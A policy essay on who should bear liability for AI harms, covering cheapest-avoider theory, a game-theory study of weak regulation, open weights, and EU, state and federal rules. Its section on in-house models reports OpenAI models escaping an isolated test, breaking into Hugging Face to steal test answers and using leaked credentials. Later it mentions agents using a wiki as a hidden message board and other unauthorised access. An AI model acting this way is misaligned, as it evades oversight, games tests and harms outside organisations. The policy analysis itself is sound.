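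| A fraudster sends a convincing phishing email | Continues with almost any current model | Continues | Mostly the fraudster |

The table shows where a harm comes from, but not who can best prevent it. For example, a browser's maker can stop an exploit by fixing the flaw, even with no control over the model.

The same harm can also have different sources in different cases. A very capable model might write an exploit through an ordinary chat window, while a weaker one might need special software and hundreds of attempts. In the first case the danger comes from the model, and in the second it comes from both the model and the software. If a hiring tool is unfair because the tool's maker told the model to prefer applicants without career breaks, the fault lies in the application. If the model gives lower marks to CVs from women and the maker never checked the rankings, both the model and the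 application contributed.

Goemans and colleagues use the term monoculture for the dominance of one or a few models. When this happens, the models' flaws may be invisible in any single application. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, they may all reject her for the same reason. Each hiring tool might pass its own test with a small error rate, and only someone who compared results across all the tools would notice that they were wrongly rejecting the same people.

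## Who in the supply chain can prevent the harm

Sometimes another company can prevent a harm more cheaply than the company whose product causes it. In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally make the cheapest avoider pay for an accident, meaning whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That person or company then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

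*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives the example of a steam train that sets fire to a farmer's crops. The cheapest precaution might be for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if the railway and the farmer could bargain at no cost, putting most of the liability on the farmer would be no more efficient than putting it on the railway. A railway that had to pay for the fires could pay the farmer to plant clover.

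### Two invented examples

Suppose 5,000 firms build products on the same model, which sometimes obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. The developer could find and fix this flaw for $1.2 million. Each firm could instead test its own product and add a filter for $5,000, or $25 million across all firms. If the flaw would cause an average of $4,000 of damage per product, the total damage would be $20 million, far more than the developer's fix would cost.

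If the law made only the 5,000 firms liable, each would pay for the damage rather than take a $5,000 precaution that saved it only $4,000, and the flaw would remain. Coase's argument suggests that, in theory, each firm could give the developer $240 to correct it. But organising 5,000 firms costs money, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Making the developer liable avoids this problem. If fewer than 300 firms used the model, though, the correction would cost more than the damage it prevented.

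The party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost is different when a hiring tool may be biased. Suppose an employer uses one to shortlist people for warehouse jobs that require a forklift licence. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the tool shortlists 200 men and 120 women, all of whom have the licence. Whether this suggests discrimination depends on how many applicants of each sex have licences. If 300 men and 180 women have them, the tool has chosen two thirds of the qualified applicants of each sex. If 300 women have them, it has chosen only 40% of the qualified women, compared with two thirds of the qualified men.

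The employer already has the applications, so an analyst might check them in two days for $2,000. The model's developer would have to collect applications from every employer and learn what each job required. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in who applied.

Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, argued that a well-designed model cannot guarantee fairness in every product built on it. He also thought API access made it hard for customers to test their products, because they could not examine the model and had to pay for every test. API customers still can't examine the model, but the cost of testing matters less now. At the price of GPT-6.2 Sol, the input for 2,000 applications of 1,500 tokens each costs about $6.

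Engler proposed making developers give the model itself, with its documentation, to customers who use it for hiring, medicine and other high-risk purposes. Those customers could then take full responsibility for their products. He admitted that this would probably make deliberate misuse mildly worse. The developer would also lose much of its ability to filter requests or withdraw the model.

It is often unclear who could prevent a harm most easily. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, consider an AI system that gives someone false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. As a starting point, they suggest that developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, and that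 the law might focus on users in cases of deliberate misuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives an example where the deployer is better placed than the developer. A brokerage that uses a general AI model can have its compliance team watch for breaches of securities law, which the model's developer is less able to prevent.

Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the law often can't reach users who are foreign adversaries or anonymous criminals. This is a reason to act earlier in the supply chain, though earlier rules are blunter. A hospital can forbid one use of a model, but a limit on the model's abilities affects everyone who uses it.

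Calabresi's principle can also mislead legislators if they assume that a duty on one company leaves the others' behaviour unchanged.

### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people will do. Their game has two players. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for one market, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. The game proceeds in four steps:

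1. A regulator announces the minimum level of safety, if any, that each company must reach.
2. The developer decides how safe to make the model and pays for that work.
3. The specialist decides how much safety to add at its own expense, or gives up.
4. The two companies share the revenue from the finished product in an agreed proportion.

In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that customers pay for. Let *d* be the safety of the model when it leaves the developer, and *s* the safety of the finished product. If the companies share revenue equally and each cost and price is set to 1, their profits are:

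developer's profit = ½*s* − *d*²

specialist's profit = ½*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the one before. Without regulation, each company stops when the next improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. Each therefore contributes 0.25, and the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what it would reach with no law. The developer stops spending on safety, because it knows the specialist has to reach 0.49 regardless. The specialist then does all the safety work, keeps almost no profit, and brings the product only to 0.49.

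A lower requirement can do more damage. At 0.38, the developer still earns more by doing nothing, and the product becomes almost a quarter less safe. The law causes this by removing a risk to the developer. Without a requirement, the specialist would add only 0.25, and the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing.

The same formulas give the following results for other rules:

| Minimum required | Safety of model | Safety of product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
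|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the product | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the model and 1 for the product | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With suitable requirements for both companies, the product becomes twice as safe as it was without regulation and both companies earn more. The law lets each company rely on the other to do its share of the work, which promises alone would not. Once the developer had raised the model's safety to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised. The developer would expect this and do less itself.

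Laufer and colleagues prove that in any game of this type where both companies share the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety. The range of harmful rules widens as the developer's share grows. In their June 2025 revision, they also calculated the results of 105,651 combinations of rules for a game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Some combinations again reduced safety, and others benefited both companies.

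The table also shows that a strict rule on the product alone makes it as safe as rules on both companies do, but leaves the specialist with no profit, so any unexpected expense would drive it out of business. The paper is therefore an argument against weak application rules and against making small firms pay for everything, but it doesn't show that every application rule reduces safety.

The result depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the specialist can do the developer's safety work. In the formulas, an improvement counts the same whichever company makes it. A firm that summarises doctors' notes can compensate for some neglect by the developer by checking for invented diagnoses, but it can't remove the model's ability to write malware for someone else.

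The result also depends on customers being willing to pay for safety, because a rule can only reduce safety if companies would have invested in it without the rule. A hospital will pay more for accurate summaries, but few customers will pay more for a model that refuses to help strangers attack a power station. The result therefore applies better to reliability than to misuse.

The game also has only one developer, so the specialist can't switch to another, and the game can't be used to test Mensch's prediction that application makers would press developers for better models. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that the specialist never makes the model less safe, although Laufer and colleagues note that fine-tuning can make a model less safe.

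Laufer later compared the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. He wrote in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that legislators should ask what each company needs to contribute and how the others will respond to a rule, instead of looking for the single company best placed to prevent a harm. He also said that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It shows how a weak rule could backfire, but not how often.

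### Access through an API

A developer that sells access through an API has more ways to prevent misuse than anyone else in the supply chain. It can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model entirely. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 a day after the American government's order of June 2026, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A software firm that used Fable could have switched off only its own product.

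These powers are limited because some customers hide who they are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities.

Filters also stop legitimate users. In July 2026, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. The company's security staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. The staff then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A seller can reduce this problem by giving verified defenders fuller access, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme of this kind after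 the attack.

A duty based on the sale of API access covers nearly all the companies it needs to, since few developers give away access on a large scale. But a developer has the same control over its model whether or not it charges for access.

### Released weights

Publishing a model's weights divides control over it among several parties. Dries Buytaert, founder of the free website software Drupal, describes the division in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es. The model's developer controls its training, testing and release. A site such as Hugging Face controls how it labels the files and checks them for tampering. A company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the product. Buytaert would give each party duties for the decisions it controls.

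This division works well for ordinary products. If a coding agent built on an open model deletes a customer's files, the agent's maker could have required approval for deletions. It works less well when someone downloads the model to attack a bank, because that person controls the product, the tools and the permissions. The developer's last good opportunity to prevent the attack was before it published the weights.

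A dispute over this loss of control began in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports suggested that the US government might stop American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter against restricting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days. Anthropic was then the only one of the three leading American developers that had not joined the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

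The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that outsiders can find and repair faults in an open model. It also says that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because criminals can break into them and outsiders may not notice their faults.

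Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that he had never supported a ban on open-weight models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He wanted compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not for less capable ones.

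Amodei doubted that giving everyone access to AI models helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defence would take years. He thought tests should settle such questions, and that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He considered this possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

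Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic also had a direct commercial grievance, because the White House had accused Moonshot of using Fable's answers to build Kimi K3. The letter's signatories included Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and cloud companies that rent out computers for the same purpose. Andreessen Horowitz and Mistral also signed.

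In September Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). On 20 November the two House committees published their report on Chinese open models, after a seven-month investigation of companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the companies were using such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

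The committees compared the trend with the spread of Huawei equipment, which American telephone companies kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without revealing where it came from.

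Hacking was another concern. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

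This is a serious problem for Calabresi's principle, because the cheapest avoider may be outside the law's reach. Zhipu could have kept its weights private, but Congress can't easily force it to do so. Congress can regulate the American companies that use the model, and the committees' recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running" move in that direction. Such rules could help a company find and replace a faulty model but, as Amodei pointed out, would not stop a criminal from downloading it. Rules for companies such as Airbnb would not have prevented the attack in the autumn, when someone broke into several South Korean banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

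A duty that applies only when a model is sold would not cover free downloads. Some releases are only partly free. The committees found that new licences require certain large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate agreements. A law limited to models that developers sell might cover such a developer because of its large corporate customers, even though the attacker paid nothing.

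### Whether to exempt free models

Supporters of an exemption again argue that compliance costs protect large companies from competition. Techdirt (2026), a technology news site, accepts that safety testing is important but warns that compulsory tests could become box-ticking. David Sacks has made a similar complaint about closer scrutiny of open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

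The cost of testing is a real concern, but it is a reason to exempt weaker models, whether or not they are free. If the required tests cost $1 million, they would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but 50% to the cost of a university's $2 million model. Amodei's proposal would exempt the university if its model had no dangerous abilities. Someone would still have to decide which models were capable enough to test, and a limit set too low would again impose the cost on weaker models.

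Techdirt also noticed an inconsistency in Amodei's list of measures. He wanted to stop rivals from training their models on the answers of American ones, but a safety test would detect a dangerous ability however the developer had produced it. Techdirt concluded that stopping this kind of training would only hurt cheaper competitors. Amodei's stated reason was to keep authoritarian governments from catching up with the United States, which may be a good aim but has little to do with whether a free model needs a safety test.

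The argument that defenders need open models has better evidence. Hugging Face's staff could investigate the attack because they had a capable model that no seller could restrict. A general ban on such models would have made their work harder, but a testing requirement would have done so only if the authorities had blocked the model after the test.

Open models also let more people look for faults, but finding a fault does not repair every copy. When Drupal's security team fixes a flaw, it tells website owners to upgrade, and most have a reason to do so, but a criminal using an old version of a model has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse his requests.

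Buytaert accepts that developers should test their models, but thinks governments should rarely stop them from publishing the weights. He would let governments block a release only with clear evidence that it would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would substantially reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

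His second condition prevents useless bans. If people can already download an equally dangerous model from another country, blocking an American one achieves little. But if every government reasons this way, none will block a release. Agreements between countries would make the condition easier to meet.

Buytaert and Amodei therefore disagree less than the argument in July suggested. Both support testing capable models regardless of price. They differ mainly over how much evidence of danger a government needs before it can block a release.

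### Models used only in-house

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models.

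OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. To measure their full abilities, it had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and switched off the filters it uses in its products. It ran the test in an isolated environment without direct access to the internet.

The models used a great deal of computing power to find a way out. They then worked out that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers from its database. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models were fixated on solving the test. The models also used login details they had found exposed online to enter four accounts on other services.

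OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity inside the company. Hugging Face detected the attack separately and had begun to contain it before OpenAI made contact. On 28 July OpenAI added that it had never intended to release the prototype, and that it had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

Nobody had bought anything or used an application, so a rule for hiring tools or chatbots would not have applied. A rule about the filters in OpenAI's products would not have applied either, because the test deliberately left those filters out. A duty that applies once a model is sold might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold, but not the prototype. OpenAI has not said how much each model contributed to the attack.

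OpenAI could clearly have prevented the harm with the least effort, by securing one test environment. The models could have attacked any company that seemed to have the answers, so otherwise every such company would have had to defend itself against an attacker of this ability. Hugging Face could limit the damage, but it had no way to know that the test was taking place. The incident involved no application makers or users, so none could have prevented it.

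Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for much of what they learned. When Fortune reported on the incident on 24 July, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI later arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour.

Two members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. Developers would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the records. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch'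 bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The reporting duty would have been more useful in this case than the shutdown switch, since Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker it could not identify. A shutdown switch helps only after someone has noticed the problem. The revenue condition is harder to justify. It would cover OpenAI, but if both conditions had to be met, a company that had spent billions on a model and sold nothing would be exempt, even if it ran the same test with the same result.

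The incident also complicates the case for compulsory testing. Developers test for dangerous abilities by asking models to use them, often without the usual safeguards, so a law that requires more tests could cause more such accidents. The law would need to set standards for isolating and monitoring models during tests, and those standards would have to apply before the developer decides whether to sell the model, give it away or keep it.

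## What model-level rules require and what they have done so far

In early December 2026 the European Commission was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, partly over the attack on Hugging Face. The investigations would test whether the EU's rules for models cover an accident inside a developer's laboratory. American states have also passed rules for models, but a bill in Congress would replace them. The White House reviews new models under a framework it has not published.

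### Duties in the EU

Since August 2025, the AI Act has put duties on any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU. The company must document the model, share some of the documentation with authorities and downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains.

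Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a potential to cause large-scale harm, must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of such risks includes chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, but the developer can try to persuade the Commission that it does not, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

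The Act leaves most of the detail on how to carry out these duties to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the law in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under that chapter, a developer decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests its model against that level, and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. It must also send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach.

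Under the Code, developers still set many of their own limits, as they would have under the "mandatory self-regulation" that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023. The main difference is that the EU can now punish a company that breaks the underlying law.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Before giving such an order, it normally holds talks with the developer, who can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, covers access to models, the choice of outside experts and a developer's right to answer preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing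 Act* (2026).

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing to answer a request for information, or giving a misleading answer, is punishable in itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

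A recall would work well against a model behind an API. For an open-weight model it could stop only official downloads and commercial hosting.

The AI Office also has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety across the whole office at 40.

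### From first questions to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and one for downstream developers to report problems. The second channel could help a small firm that has no power to negotiate with its supplier.

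More than 30 companies received requests, so the evaluation unit had roughly one employee for each. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

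In September OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The company had filed an incident report with the Commission. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when this one had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

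On 11 September a journalist asked Regnier what the EU could do about OpenAI's agents. He replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but he did not announce a plan to use this power. Cornelißen thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents, but considered a recall unlikely.

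By mid-October the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In this first round of requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute.

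On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. The European Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's unreleased prototype seems to fit this exemption. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the Hugging Face attack, is harder to fit under it, because OpenAI had begun a limited release in late June and may already have been supplying the model when the attack took place. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If lawyers who doubt this are right, the EU's rules have much the same gap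 as a duty that begins only when a model is sold.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect a year later. Illinois's SB 315 still needed the governor's signature in June, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared the three. By late July, the sponsors of a federal bill were listing SB 315 among existing state statutes.

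All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put heavier duties on those with large revenues. California sets the threshold at $500 million a year. A developer's duties therefore depend on the amount of computation used to train its model and on its revenue, but not on what customers use the model for.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it judges catastrophic risks, protects its weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. According to the New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, California's threshold for a catastrophe is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but must still publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions.

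The states differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and checks:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

These penalties are small compared with the EU's. The company with €20 billion in turnover could pay about half an hour's revenue for one violation in California. But a developer that ignored several duties could commit many violations, and it might lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety rules.

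The laws let developers write much of the standard they have to meet, and the threat of a penalty gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A company that promises to "consider appropriate measures" takes on almost no duty, whereas a promise to delay any model that can write a working exploit would bind it strictly. Publishing the frameworks helps a little, since journalists and rival companies can compare them.

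The state laws also define a critical incident narrowly. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, an incident generally counts only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a federal alternative, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers developers based on their training compute and sets how much they must do based on their revenue and spending. Revenue and spending are measured over the previous 36 months, with related companies counted together.

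| Developer | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; reports of critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; reports of catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
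| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by an independent verifier |

The Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute threshold. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spent another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would bring the model under the Act.

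"Loss of control" of a frontier model would be a critical incident even if nobody was hurt. That would cover an escape like the one at OpenAI, if the model exceeded the threshold.

The definition of catastrophic risk partly reflects marginal risk. It covers weapons help that is "not publicly available" and excludes information people can find in similar form elsewhere. Availability from another AI model does not count, so a developer could not defend its model by pointing out that a free Chinese model gives the same instructions. This prevents developers from using one another's releases as an excuse, though it may also require precautions that achieve little because the other model is already available.

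#### Auditors and verifiers

An auditor would check whether a large developer follows its own framework. For the largest developers, a verifier would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which deals with vague promises. The government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks.

The verifier judges whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This addresses part of Leicht's complaint that product regulation considers harms without benefits, but nobody knows how to do the calculation reliably. A verifier would have to compare faster medical research, for example, with a small and disputed chance of a deadly epidemic.

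The developer would choose and pay its verifier. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. The bill would license verifiers to limit this danger. A verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

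A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons and state what the developer must do to have the order lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

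Anthropic lacked these protections when the government restricted its models through export controls in June. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a future administration might avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as keeping technology from foreign competitors.

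#### Gaps in the tiers

The revenue test leaves a gap because it brings back a condition that has little to do with danger. A company could spend $10 billion developing models for its own use, earn less than $50 million in revenue and remain in the lowest tier. It would have to report critical incidents, and the Secretary could suspend its work, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit.

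Emergency orders would also apply only to models above 10^26 operations, so they could not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The duties in a safety framework apply only to models above the same threshold, even for a company in the highest tier.

Officials could not correct this themselves. The bill requires them to consider advances in algorithms when they review the thresholds, but only allows them to raise them, although better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. Congress could fix the problem by letting officials lower the thresholds too or, as in the EU, add particular models to those covered.

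### Who would regulate uses

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the bill aims to displace. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal rules.

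The federal government would regulate the most powerful models and their developers, while states would keep most rules on applications. States could still regulate people who deploy or use AI, protect children, set rules for their own AI purchases and apply general laws such as those on fraud. California, for example, could require an employer to check a hiring tool for bias, but it could not require its own audit of a model for catastrophic risks.

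Earlier proposals would have gone further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked for three years any state law specifically regulating model development. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that many laws do not separate development from use. A state law about how companies offer chatbots to teenagers might survive under the draft, but a court might reject a requirement to retrain the model behind them.

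The FRONTIER Act's narrower wording reduces this problem by listing the subjects that states may not regulate, but some disputes would remain. If a state required a developer to test whether a chatbot's model encourages suicide, the developer could call this a rule about auditing models, while the state could call it a rule to protect children. The state's description seems better, since the test has nothing to do with what the bill means by a catastrophe.

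State rules for frontier models differ less than supporters of a single federal law suggest when they complain that companies would otherwise face 50 different sets of rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A developer could probably write one framework for California, New York and Illinois and follow the shortest reporting deadline in all three. The case for a single federal law would be stronger if more states added conflicting tests.

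### The unpublished federal framework

On 2 June 2026, before Obernolte's bill, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework. Developers would give the government early access to their most capable models so that officials could check them for dangers to national security and cybersecurity. The order says it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

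OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 later that month. On 26 June it instead gave the model to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a licensing system without a statute. It argues that OpenAI could not treat the request as optional because it had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. As hypothetical examples of abuse, the centre warns that officials could secretly favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political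 party early access to a model before an election.

The administration responds that the order calls the framework voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. This seems right in the strict legal sense, because a company needs a licence only if releasing its product without one is illegal, and nothing in the order made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But a company may reasonably obey a "request" from a government that shut down a competitor's products two weeks earlier.

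The GPT-5.6 release is strong evidence of government pressure, but it shows little about how the finished framework works, because OpenAI released the model more than a month before the administration completed the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials delayed or changed any of them.

Keeping some of the tests secret is reasonable, since publishing a method for finding security flaws could help attackers. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the list of companies covered, the time limits and the right of appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to define the power and let courts review its use. The FRONTIER Act would do much of this for emergencies, but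 it would not require the government to publish its voluntary framework.

### What compliance costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of model rules was made before any of them applied. In *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), law professor Philipp Hacker cited a study that put compliance at roughly 1% of total development cost for models trained with about 10^24 operations. He concluded that companies such as Mistral could afford basic safety rules.

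This is weak evidence about the present rules. Models of that size reach only a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American one. The study also came out before the Code of Practice set detailed duties. No comparable figure seems to exist for what developers have spent since then.

For the largest developers, even 1% of spending would pay for a lot of compliance work. At a company that had spent $10 billion over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, it would come to about $33 million a year. That could employ 110 specialists at $300,000 each, about three times the staff of the EU's evaluation unit. A small company would find the same duties much harder to afford, which is a good reason for tiers.

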